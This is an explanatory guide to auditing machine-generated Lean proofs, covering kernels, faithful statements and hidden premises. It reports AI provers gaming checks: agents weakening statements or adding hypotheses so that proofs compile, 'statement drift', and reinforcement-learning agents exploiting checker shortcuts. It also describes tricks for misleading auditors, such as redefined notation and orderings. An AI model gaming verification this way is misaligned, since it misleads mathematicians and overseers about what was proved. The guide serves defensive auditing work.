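# How to audit machine-generated formal proofs and their premises

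## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A formal proof is a derivation in a precise logical language, complete enough that a program can check every step. A proof in a mathematics journal is looser and leaves gaps for expert readers to fill. People write formal proofs in proof assistants, which are programs that store formal statements with their proofs and check the proofs. The most relevant here are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The first working proof assistant was Automath, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived in 1968 (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022, *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*).

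Machine checking has always appealed partly because some proofs are too long for people to check. The proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, ran to more than 500 pages and left nearly 2,000 special cases to a computer. Many mathematicians objected that nobody could check it by hand. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* reports that Georges Gonthier later formalised the whole proof, including the special cases.

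AI systems have since made such lengths ordinary. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran groups of coding agents on several scientific fields and got more results than they could review in months, some with formal proofs. They also recount OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on a proof that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report and still had to confirm, among other things, that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim. A program can therefore accept a proof before people have settled what it proves. A very small example shows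 how this can happen.

### One small theorem, from source text to kernel

If p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. In Lean an author might write:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact And.right h
  · exact And.left h
```

`Prop` is the type of propositions, `∧` means "and", and `h` is a name for the assumption that p ∧ q holds. The claim, q ∧ p, is between the last colon of the first line and `:=`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The lines under `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `apply And.intro` splits the goal into its two halves, and each `exact` line proves one of them.

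Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what happens next. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Macro expansion replaces convenient notation with more basic syntax, so that `p ∧ q` becomes `And p q`. The elaborator, by far the more complicated part, works out whatever the author left implicit and runs the tactics. Out of it comes a proof term, the complete derivation:

```lean
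fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The `@` signs only mean that every argument is written out. Reading the term requires knowing that Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, which Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains at length. A proof of "A implies B" is then a function from proofs of A to proofs of B. The term above splits a proof of p ∧ q into its two parts and recombines them in the opposite order, as a function might swap the two entries of a pair.

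The script is no longer used at this point. Lean's *Tactics* prints the identical terms produced by two different scripts for a similar theorem. The single line `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` would also have produced the same term here.

The term and the statement now go to the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is accepted. The kernel does no searching. It computes the type of the term and compares the result with the type that the author declared:

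1. Take p and q to be propositions and h to be a proof of `And p q`.
2. By the definition of `And`, the expression `@And.right p q h` has type q, and `@And.left p q h` has type p.
3. `@And.intro q p` requires a proof of q and then a proof of p. It has both, so the result has type `And q p`.
4. Put the assumptions back in front, and the whole term has type `∀ (p q : Prop), And p q → And q p`.

That is the declared statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. In general the two types need only be "definitionally equal", meaning that they agree after the kernel unfolds definitions and carries out computations. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by the pseudonymous developer ammkrn, describes this comparison as the point where a proof is really tested. If a faulty tactic had assembled the halves in their old order, the term would have had type `And p q`, the comparison would have failed, and the kernel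 would have rejected the term whatever the tactic reported.

### What acceptance means

Write φ for the formal statement, D for the definitions it draws on, Γ for the premises and t for the proof term. Acceptance by a correct kernel then means

> Γ ⊢ t : φ, under the definitions D

or, in words, that t is a derivation of φ from the premises Γ, with the terms in φ defined as in D. For `swap`, D contains the definition of `And`, and Γ contains no axioms at all. (The hypothesis p ∧ q sits inside φ, to the left of the arrow. Lean lets an author write it on either side of the colon, and the theorem is the same. Anyone who wants to use the theorem still has to supply it.) The documentation of a small proof assistant, Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, describes its own "QED" as a "deliberately narrow claim" of this kind: a small checker has validated one explicit proof term against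 the goal that opened the session.

The kernel can accept a proof of a false statement if one of the premises is false. Lean's own textbook gives an example in which declaring `axiom unsound : False` adds a contradiction to the premises Γ, making it possible to prove 1 = 0 in a few words. The kernel is right to accept this proof, because 1 = 0 follows from a contradiction. The fault is in the added axiom, which an auditor can find using Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem.

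Errors in definitions can be harder to notice. If an earlier file had changed the notation `∧` to mean "or", the first line of `swap` would look the same. It would still be provable, with a different script, because "p or q" implies "q or p". The theorem would be true and the kernel would accept it, but someone who read only that line would think it was a theorem about "and".

So an auditor has to examine the statement φ together with D, the premises Γ, and the derivation t. The kernel can settle whether t derives φ from Γ, but not whether φ is the claim that someone made in English or whether Γ should be accepted.

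The checker is a fourth object, because acceptance is evidence only if the checker works. In July 2026, for instance, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that could let a malicious program obtain a proof of anything. Everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be real is usually called the trusted base. ammkrn relays a list of its contents from Mario Carneiro, who has studied Lean's type theory closely. The list includes the soundness of the logic, as well as the hardware, firmware and operating system the checker runs on. If the proof never leaves Lean, the trusted base also includes the parser and the elaborator. Exporting the proof term and checking it with a separate program removes them from the trusted base but adds that program and its compiler.

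The inventory leaves out tactics, however large or badly written, because they can only propose terms. The kernel will catch any mistake the elaborator makes in translating the proof. But the elaborator also translates the statement, and if it turns the author's text into a different proposition, the kernel will check a proof of that proposition instead.

### The de Bruijn criterion

The design that keeps tactics out of the trusted base goes back to Automath. In notes on small kernels, pqnelson traces the name "de Bruijn criterion" to a 1997 paper by the logician Henk Barendregt. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) quotes Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's later definition, under which a proof assistant meets the criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". If the complete derivation is available and the checking program is small enough for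 people to understand, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a person, a heuristic search or a language model, or whether the software that found it is full of bugs.

The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, is very small, with fewer than 500 lines of code according to Science News. Lean's kernel is written in C++, and there are independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself. ammkrn thinks that writing another would take more than an afternoon but that an amateur could do it.

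Isabelle and the HOL systems instead use the LCF architecture, named after a series of provers that Robin Milner built in the 1970s. The shared machine at Stanford could address little more than a megabyte of memory, and complete proofs filled it, so Milner had the program store theorems and discard the steps that proved them. To keep this safe, he made "theorem" a protected data type, whose values the program can create only by applying the rules of inference. Paulson defends the design against its critics, but he grants that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because there is no separate proof object for an independent checker to verify. That seems to me a real drawback when the proof comes from a stranger, and it is one reason to care which system the stranger used.

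### Is it a theorem, and what theorem is it?

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), Robert Pollack asked what a reader should do when given computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. He separated two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system, which a machine can check because the question is formal. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end means what Fermat meant. Because Fermat's statement is informal, no machine can settle this question.

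For the formal question, Pollack advises reading a checker instead of the proof. A simple checker is far shorter than almost any interesting formal proof, so a reader can understand it well enough to trust it, and then trust what it accepts. Pollack does repeat a remark by J Moore, who co-wrote the prover NQTHM, that for a long time its code was longer than all the proofs anyone had checked with it, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs. Readers can also run several checkers on several machines. Pollack thought it "incredible" that independent platforms would give the same wrong result because of their own bugs, and worried more about the checking program.

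Pollack was answering De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, by discussing and reusing it, and that a machine-checked proof can only be accepted whole or rejected. Pollack accepted their account of trust but rejected their conclusion, because many people can check a formal proof independently, and that is also a social process. I think he had the stronger argument, but he conceded that belief in a checked proof depends on physical hardware behaving as its designers expect. Formally verifying the hardware and system software would produce another enormous proof, which would also need a trusted checker. He concluded that his approach was valuable in practice but did not quite make believing a formal proof the same as believing a conventional one.

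According to his argument, auditors addressing the informal question need to read only the outstanding assumptions, the formal statement, and the definitions that the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. They can skip the lemmas in between because the checker has verified them. But auditors read text on a screen, while the checker works on an internal tree, so they have to trust the program that prints the tree as text. They also have to trust the tool that lists the assumptions.

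The length of the list depends on the theorem. Pollack thought this part no harder than for a conventional proof, and that is surely right for Fermat's last theorem, which needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. It was nearly as easy for a recent AI-made proof. In September 2025 a system named Gauss produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, a century-old result about how the primes are distributed. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, noted that its final statement used just one definition from outside Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. He also asked whether one can "blindly trust" the definitions inside Mathlib, and suggested tracing them back to ones that many other theorems already use. Paulson is more pessimistic about proofs that concern the physical world or software, where no textbook supplies the definitions. He complains in particular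 that computer security researchers have often set up the formal model in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted.

### Honest and malicious authors

How closely an auditor must check a proof depends on where it came from. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt aims to produce a valid proof. It and the tactics behind it may contain mistakes, but it contains no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious attempt contains code designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious category.

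The manual gives no reason for being this strict, even though most such proofs presumably contain no trick, but the reason is probably that machine errors are selected differently from human ones. An honest person's mistakes have no connection with the checker's weaknesses. Someone who misreads a lemma will usually get a type mismatch, and it would take a strange coincidence for the mistake to hit a bug in the kernel instead. But when developers train a system by rewarding accepted proofs, a trick that gets a bad proof accepted earns the same reward as a good proof, so training strengthens both. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." Something similar can happen without any training, when a user runs a model a thousand times and keeps the one attempt that the checker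 accepted. The model need not intend to deceive in either case, because selecting for accepted proofs also selects for errors the checker misses.

A Lean source file also offers plenty to exploit because it is a program. Its tactics can perform arbitrary actions while Lean builds the file, and its commands can change the notation for everything that follows. A malicious file can compromise the auditor's computer, after which checks run on that computer provide little assurance.

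The manual puts every unreviewed AI proof in the malicious class, but reserves its strictest procedure for "high risk scenarios", such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI". This leaves it unclear how strictly to audit an ordinary AI-written proof of an ordinary lemma. I would go by the classification, because the auditor knows whether a competent person has reviewed the file, and it is much harder to find out whether the model that wrote it is aligned.

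In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao gave a similar warning to a wider public. A group of mathematicians had posted ten research problems as a challenge, First Proof, and were about to reveal their solutions. Tao expected a wave of AI-generated claims, some trustworthy and some dubious. He wrote that a Lean formalisation can give extremely high confidence in a proof when people use it correctly, but that a "Lean certificate" produced by an AI without supervision from a Lean expert may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". The proof might add axioms beyond Lean's standard three, or use malicious metaprogramming, code that interferes with how Lean processes the file. The formal statement might also contain a subtle error that lets the proof succeed on a technicality. Tao pointed out that this is a particular risk when an AI also wrote the statement.

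## Does the formal statement say what is claimed?

A checker does not receive the English claim as input, so it cannot compare the formal statement with it. A second program could translate the English into Lean and compare the two versions, but someone would then have to judge whether that translation was right. Eventually a person has to read a formal statement, work out what it means, and judge whether it is faithful, that is, whether it matches what the claimant meant.

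The formal statement doesn't always match the claim, even in finished work. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts with Lean proofs. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points to one manuscript that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape glued together from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out this requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the proof.

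### One equation over the natural numbers

Take the claim that subtracting one from a number and then adding one gives the number back. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) a direct translation is

```lean
theorem sub_add (n : Nat) : (n - 1) + 1 = n
```

For n = 5 the left side is 4 + 1, which is 5. For n = 0 it contains 0 − 1, which is not a natural number. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0. The left side is then 0 + 1, and the equation becomes 1 = 0. A single counterexample refutes a statement about all n, and Lean accepts the refutation:

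```lean
theorem sub_add_fails : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, (n - 1) + 1 = n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

Here `h` is an assumed proof of the equation for every n, `h 0` is the case n = 0, and `decide` shows by computation that this case is false.

An author could repair the statement by adding the hypothesis `0 < n`, or by replacing `Nat` with `Int`, the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1. Lean can prove both versions, but they are different theorems, because the first excludes zero and the second also covers the negative numbers. Choosing between them requires knowing what the claim was for.

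This mistake at least comes to light, because nobody can prove the statement. Other slips leave it provable. With a suitable proof, the kernel will accept each of these:

```lean
theorem weaker   (n : Nat) : n ≤ (n - 1) + 1
theorem narrower (n : Nat) (h : 100 < n) : (n - 1) + 1 = n
theorem vacuous  (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : (n - 1) + 1 = n
```

`weaker` replaces the equation with an inequality that holds even at 0. `narrower` covers only numbers above 100. In `vacuous`, the hypothesis meant to repair the statement is backwards and requires a natural number below 0. No such number exists, so the theorem is true but applies to no number, and `n = n + 1` could be proved from the same hypothesis.

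The subtraction convention can also make the formal version of a false claim provable. The claim "a − b is never negative" is false for ordinary subtraction, but `a - b ≥ 0` holds for all natural numbers in Lean.

### Weaker conclusions and extra hypotheses

A formal theorem that is stronger than the claim does no harm once it is proved, because the claim follows from it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. In one example, the Lean version of a linear-algebra exercise omits the condition that the vector space has finite dimension. The exercise is true in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean has, so a proof of the Lean version would also settle the original, although the paper calls the condition essential. Omitting a condition is still a risk for whoever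 sets the problem, because the stronger statement may be false and therefore impossible to prove.

Auditors of a finished proof should worry more about theorems that are weaker than the claim. In another problem from the same audit, the task in English is to prove an inequality and find when equality holds, but the Lean statement contains only the inequality.

Statements can also be weakened during a long project. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalise a hundred-page proof in quantum complexity theory. One lemma had to produce operators that were close to a given measurement and acted on the same space. An early Lean version allowed a trivial operator on an unrelated one-dimensional space. The proof compiled, but the next step of the argument could not use the result. Lu and colleagues call it "statement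 drift" when a statement that is hard to prove changes until it is provable.

Agents can also add a hypothesis and so avoid proving it. Grechuk (2025), in *Understanding output of Lean web interface*, brought such a case to the Lean community's forum. He had asked Aristotle, an AI prover, to formalise his proof that y² + x³y + z³ + 3 is never zero for integers x, y and z. After about 30 hours it returned a file whose main theorem amounts to

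```lean
theorem returned (x y z : ℤ) :
    CubicResidueProperty → Buell3Property →
      y^2 + x^3 * y + z^3 + 3 ≠ 0
```

The equation is the right one, but anyone who wants to use the theorem must first prove `CubicResidueProperty` and `Buell3Property`. The mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel replied that a complete proof would also prove these two properties. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, added that nobody could judge the theorem without seeing how the properties were defined, since anything would be easy to prove if one of them meant 2 + 2 = 5.

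In the project that Lu and colleagues describe, agents could make a lemma compile by assuming the existence of an object that they were supposed to construct. A search for `sorry` does not detect this. On 29 April 2026, only one explicit `sorry` remained, but 114 of the 283 target declarations were still not fully formalised. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry`s rose to a peak of ten, even though the project was closer to completion.

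### Hypotheses that nothing interesting satisfies

Real vacuous theorems are harder to spot than one that assumes `n < 0`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an early version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The theorem was supposed to assume that N is the smallest period of a sequence, but it assumed that no number below N, including zero, is a period. Every sequence repeats after zero places, so no sequence satisfied the hypotheses.

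Satisfiable hypotheses can also exclude every case of interest. Qiu and colleagues describe a theorem from FormalSLT, a Lean library for statistical learning theory, about a running sum of random steps. In the source, each step averages zero given everything known beforehand, and its value becomes known one moment later. The Lean version required the value to be known beforehand. A step whose value is already known equals its own average, so every step had to be zero, and the theorem covered only sums that never change. The developers later corrected it.

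### The same words with a different meaning

A wrong definition can make a formal theorem miss the intended claim even when the theorem's own text is correct. In the paper that Lu and colleagues formalised, an operator given as a sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix expression. An early Lean draft defined the operator as that matrix expression. This made the equation true by definition, so the agents had proved nothing about sums over edges.

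Library conventions can also make a formal statement differ from the intended claim, even in ordinary-looking arithmetic. In Lean, 2/0 and the real square root of −1 are both 0. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) gives an example from control engineering, where one estimates an unknown parameter θ by dividing a measured output by the input that caused it. With zero input, the formula in Lean gives 0/0 = 0, whatever θ is. The claim that the estimate equals θ is therefore false in Lean until the author adds the hypothesis that the input is not zero. The convention exposed the missing assumption here by making the claim false, but an assumption stays hidden when the statement happens to remain true with the zeros put in.

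Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such patterns on 13 released versions of their five collections, which together hold about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks flagged 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 natural-number subtractions that might stop at 0. Many of these warnings are false alarms, because the condition that makes the expression safe may appear where the checker could not recognise it. The checker also produced a certificate that the statement was defective for 398 of the 4,833 findings of all kinds.

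Types can also change what a statement means. `(2 : ℤ) - 3` is −1, but if Lean subtracts in the natural numbers and then converts to an integer, as in `((2 - 3 : ℕ) : ℤ)`, the result is 0. Lean also looks up the meaning of symbols such as `+` and `<` through type classes, which record the operations and laws that a type has. A submitted file can declare its own ordering on the integers, under which every number is less than every other, making `a < b` easy to prove without changing the statement's text. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of open problems in Lean, lists such redefined instances among the tricks that its evaluation must guard against. A typing error can also change the statement, because with Lean's auto-implicit option on, a misspelt type name can become a new variable instead of causing an error.

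### When the display is wrong

Pollack said auditors have to trust the way a system prints theorems. But a system can display a theorem as something other than what it proved, a fault Freek Wiedijk called "Pollack-inconsistency."

A printed formal statement can mislead even when nobody intends it to. For example, Lean can prove `2 - 3 = 0` for natural numbers. By default, Lean omits the types of the numbers when it prints this theorem, so the output looks identical to the false statement that 2 − 3 = 0 for integers. An auditor can look for this problem by parsing the printed text again and checking whether it produces the same internal statement. The integer version fails this check because Lean interprets the text without types as a statement about natural numbers.

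A dishonest author can also make Lean display a misleading statement, because declaring a notation normally changes how Lean prints terms as well as how it reads them. If a file declares `GoldbachConjecture` as notation for `True`, Lean will display a proof of `True` as a proof of `GoldbachConjecture`. Rute lists misleading printing, changed notation and changed conversions between types among the questions that the usual checks leave open. Auditors can tell Lean to print every hidden argument and no notation, which makes the output long and unpleasant to read but much harder to misread.

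### Five tests of a statement

**Reading the definitions.** There is no substitute for reading the statement and every definition it depends on, as Pollack asked. This is often less work than it sounds. In a Lean project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 declarations, but only 14 are left to read after a tool discards those needed only for proofs. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 statements from 18 projects. The typical statement depended on about ten declarations from its own project, though two depended on more than 4,700.

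If the reader makes no mistake, reading shows what the theorem means, but it cannot correct an error in the source. One problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables swapped, so a faithful translation of the problem is false.

The MIP* = RE project shows what a thorough reading involves. The theorem is about a referee who questions two powerful provers that share quantum entanglement but cannot talk to each other. The formalised component concerns a test of whether their answers come from a single low-degree polynomial. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. One author of the original paper then compared the top-level Lean theorem with the published one and worked with the formalisation team to review the underlying definitions "down to Lean primitives".

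Zhengfeng Ji is an author of both papers, so he is well placed to know what the theorem should mean, but this was not an outside audit. Someone who has believed a theorem for years may read the intended meaning into a formula. The Lean theorem also differs from the printed one on purpose, because the proof attempt showed that a parameter k must be greater than 0 and that the printed condition k ≥ md must become k ≥ 400md. The team kept 25 notes on places where the paper and the formalisation had disagreed, and an outside reader needs them to tell a correction from a mistake.

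**Exhibiting an example.** If an auditor can construct an object that satisfies all the hypotheses, the theorem is not vacuous. For `narrower` above, the number 101 is enough. The object should be typical of what the theorem is meant to cover, though. In the FormalSLT theorem, steps that are always zero satisfy the faulty hypotheses, so that example proves only that the theorem isn't vacuous. A fair coin toss worth +1 or −1 would have exposed the error, because the theorem was meant to cover it but the hypotheses exclude it. Sometimes nobody can supply an example. Mathematicians have proved theorems about odd perfect numbers without knowing whether any exist.

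**Trying to prove the negation.** A proof of the negation shows that the formal statement is false, so either the translation or the original claim is wrong. Failing to find one shows very little, since the prover may be too weak. This test is best done before anyone has proved the statement, because afterwards the negation can be proved only if the system or its axioms are inconsistent. An auditor with a finished proof can still try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.

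The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly use AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, to try to prove and disprove their statements. When people inspect the proofs and disproofs it finds, they mostly discover errors in the statements.

**Deriving known consequences.** A correct definition of "prime" should make 7 prime and 1 not prime. The same collection contains 2,144 small test statements of this sort and 608 basic facts about new definitions, together more than a third of its 7,559 statements. Failing such a test proves that something is wrong, but passing it covers only the case tested. Rute recommends a stronger test, used in an earlier formalisation called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which is to prove a set of theorems that only one definition can satisfy. A consequence that follows too easily is also suspicious. In the early draft, the identity about edge sums held immediately,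 which was a sign that something was wrong.

**Proving equivalence with an independent formulation.** Two people can formalise a claim separately and then prove that each version implies the other. However, any two theorems imply each other, even if they are unrelated. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", both already proved in Lean's library. A prover can show that the first implies the second by ignoring the first and proving the second outright, and can do the same in the other direction. A stronger prover will find such proofs for more unrelated pairs.

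Under two of four prompts, a language model proved that each statement implied the other in about two in five of the pairs that differed in meaning. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the steps a proof may use to turn one statement into the other. It may rearrange the logic, rewrite with equations and equivalences from the library, change variables, and weaken a statement in a few simple ways. Their program checks the proof term to see whether the proof uses only these steps, apart from some exceptions that it records. It accepted none of the 104 pairs that differed in meaning and, with the best prompt, 330 of the 407 pairs that had the same meaning. Because it rejects about a fifth of the pairs with the same meaning, a rejection is only weak evidence that two statements differ.

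Auditors can avoid the trap more simply by comparing definitions instead of finished theorems. A proof that every set satisfies definition A exactly when it satisfies definition B has to use both definitions, because some sets satisfy them and others don't. Even then, the first formulation is only as trustworthy as the second, and if one model wrote both, they may contain the same mistake. For a famous problem, the literature may contain independent formulations, as it does for the Riemann hypothesis.

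### Writing a challenge file

Most of these tests become easier when the statement is short and stands by itself. Answering Grechuk on 3 December 2025, Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, suggested how people should publish AI-generated proofs and anything else that readers have reason to doubt. The claim goes into a file of its own, without its proof. That file imports nothing except Mathlib, declares no notation, and contains few definitions or ideally none. The proof can be in other files, arranged in any way the author likes, as long as it ends in a theorem whose type is the proposition from the first file. For Grechuk's equation the statement file could be

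```lean
import Mathlib
set_option autoImplicit false

/-- y² + x³y + z³ + 3 is never zero for integers x, y, z. -/
def NoIntegerSolutions : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z : ℤ, y^2 + x^3 * y + z^3 + 3 ≠ 0
```

and the proof files would have to end with

```lean
theorem main : NoIntegerSolutions := by
  ...
```

The theorem that Aristotle returned has two extra hypotheses, so its type differs from `NoIntegerSolutions`, and Lean would reject it as a proof of that statement until someone proved both hypotheses. The auditor doesn't have to spot them in a long file, because a program can compare the submitted theorem with the challenge file.

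The `def` names a proposition without asserting it. Many authors instead write a theorem and put `sorry` where the proof should be. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that Lean then lets a prover cite the statement as though someone had proved it. For collections of problems, they recommend Lean's keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without making it usable in other proofs.

Stating some claims requires new definitions. Morrison says the author should submit those definitions to Mathlib, where other people will review them. This is good advice for a major theorem, but the process is rather slow for other results. A reasonable substitute is to put the definitions in the challenge file, along with a few test theorems and an example that satisfies the hypotheses, and have a person read all of it.

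If an auditor writes the statement file before seeing the proof, the statement can't drift towards whatever the prover managed to prove. *Formal Conjectures* provides statements of this kind for well-known problems. According to its maintainers, the Lean proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes equations uses the collection's existing statement, with changes only to imports, attributes, namespace and notation. Reusing an existing statement is much better evidence of faithfulness than producing one together with the proof, but an auditor should still compare the notation.

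A model that writes both the formal statement and its proof does not necessarily distort the statement to make the proof easier. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested for this by giving 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Between 87 and 99 per cent of the outputs compiled, and they found no evidence of systematic gaming when a model wrote the statement and proof together. But these were short exercises, whereas the drift in the MIP* = RE project appeared over weeks of work on lemmas that were hard to prove.

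### Open problems solved in the wrong form

Paul Erdős left many open problems, which a website now collects and *Formal Conjectures* translates into Lean. In 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean version of problem 124, and it found a proof. Accounts differ on what it had solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unintended extra hypothesis in the Lean statement, and says the proof did not rely on it.

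Both accounts may be right. An extra hypothesis is a fault in the Lean translation, and if the proof never uses it, deleting it fixes the theorem. A problem can also be weaker than Erdős intended because the English text is wrong or incomplete, and deleting the hypothesis would not fix that. So the case is poor evidence of a harmful translation error, but it shows that a claim to have "solved problem 124" needs to specify the exact statement proved.

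*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) documents a clearer case, in which the website's wording was vague and an AI-generated proof settled one version of the problem without anyone knowing whether it was the intended one. Participants in the site's forum then agreed on what the problem should say. On 5 January 2026, a user named Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof the next day. Both proofs dealt with precise statements, but people who knew the subject had to judge which one answered Erdős's question.

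The collection's maintainers classify errors by whether they come from the translation, from something the English leaves unsaid, or from a mistake in the English. They have corrected 291 errors, at least 83 per cent of which came from the translation. They also audited a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest simpler material, and found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven of the 14 had shifted in meaning but were still at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. If that is typical, unfaithful statements lead to wasted attempts more often than to false claims of success. But a prover that keeps only its successes will never report the impossible statements, so weakened ones will be more common among the results an auditor sees than in the whole collection.

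### How well do models judge faithfulness?

People can't read every statement when models produce thousands, so developers use programs and other models to check them. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu combined four checks: an inspection of the axioms behind each proof, a search for banned tactics, an attempt to refute the statement, and a score for how well the statement matches the English. They audited 635 published proofs of competition problems from the miniF2F collection, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry`. All 635 passed the axiom inspection if Lean's compiler is trusted, and 624 passed even if it isn't.

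The matching score gave a much worse result, flagging 15.2 per cent of the DeepSeek test items as mismatched. Those mismatches would be faults in the benchmark's statements, not in the prover. The score is crude because it relies on a language model's measure of how similar two texts are, and one missing condition barely changes a text. Yang and colleagues note that the rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that human experts found. That supports the overall rate, but the program may still have flagged the wrong items.

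Asking a model to read the statement works better, though how much better depends on the model and the instructions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check for six kinds of error in 92 problems whose errors people had already identified. It found 91 per cent of them, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real.

Qiu and colleagues tested six newer or smaller models on their 197 statements, of which 110 were unfaithful, and supplied the definitions that each statement depended on. Calling everything unfaithful would have been right 56 per cent of the time. The best result was 82.7 per cent, from GPT-6.1 Sol with a brief instruction:

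| Model and instruction | Share of unfaithful statements caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, brief | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, structured analysis | 93% | 72% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, brief | 56% | 87% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, structured analysis | 76% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, brief | 43% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, structured analysis | 56% | 80% |

The left-hand column matters most for an audit, because a missed error can leave a false claim uncorrected, while a false alarm takes only some extra reading time. Even at the best figure in that column, about one unfaithful statement in fourteen goes undetected.

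GPT-6.1 Sol's score may partly measure agreement between related models, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers and a person decided only the cases where Astra was uncertain. The benchmark also counts a theorem as unfaithful if it is strictly stronger than the source, though an auditor of a finished proof can often accept a stronger theorem.

A model can correctly call a formal statement unfaithful but give a false reason. One source in the benchmark requires a finite integral domain, a number system with subtraction. The Lean version assumes only a finite commutative semiring with a cancellation law, which need not have subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol rightly called the statement unfaithful, but it objected to something else and claimed that every such semiring can be made into a field. Qiu and colleagues refute this claim with the set {0, 1}, taking "or" as addition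 and "and" as multiplication. This set meets the Lean conditions, but 1 + x is always 1, so nothing added to 1 gives 0. A model's objection is most useful when it comes with a small example like this one, because an auditor can check the example in Lean without trusting the model.

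## Which premises does the proof rest on?

A proof that assumes something false does not establish its theorem, even if the formal statement is faithful. Premises can enter a Lean proof in five ways. An author can declare an axiom, write an assumption into the theorem as a hypothesis, or pack the assumption into a structure or type class that the theorem mentions. The proof may also import a result that nobody has proved in Lean, or accept a program's output without the kernel repeating the computation.

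Lean's `#print axioms` command automatically finds some of the premises a proof rests on. It takes one line and usually a few seconds, so an auditor should always run it, but a clean result is easy to misread.

### One assumption in three places

The equation (n − 1) + 1 = n is false for natural numbers in Lean, because it fails at 0. Here are three ways to assume it anyway and deduce that 1 = 0:

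```lean
axiom restores : ∀ n : Nat, (n - 1) + 1 = n

theorem from_axiom : 1 = 0 := restores 0

theorem from_hypothesis (h : ∀ n : Nat, (n - 1) + 1 = n) : 1 = 0 := h 0

class Restoring : Prop where
  restores : ∀ n : Nat, (n - 1) + 1 = n

theorem from_class [Restoring] : 1 = 0 := Restoring.restores 0

#print axioms from_axiom
-- 'from_axiom' depends on axioms: [restores]
#print axioms from_hypothesis
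-- 'from_hypothesis' does not depend on any axioms
#print axioms from_class
-- 'from_class' does not depend on any axioms
```

The kernel accepts all three, and `#print axioms` reports their axioms correctly. `from_hypothesis` is a true theorem, because its statement is only that 1 = 0 *if* the equation holds for every n. In the notation Γ ⊢ t : φ, the author has moved the assumption from the premises Γ into the statement φ, so `#print axioms`, which lists only axioms, does not report it. The two unproved properties in the theorem that Aristotle returned to Grechuk were also hypotheses, so they could not appear in the theorem's list of axioms.

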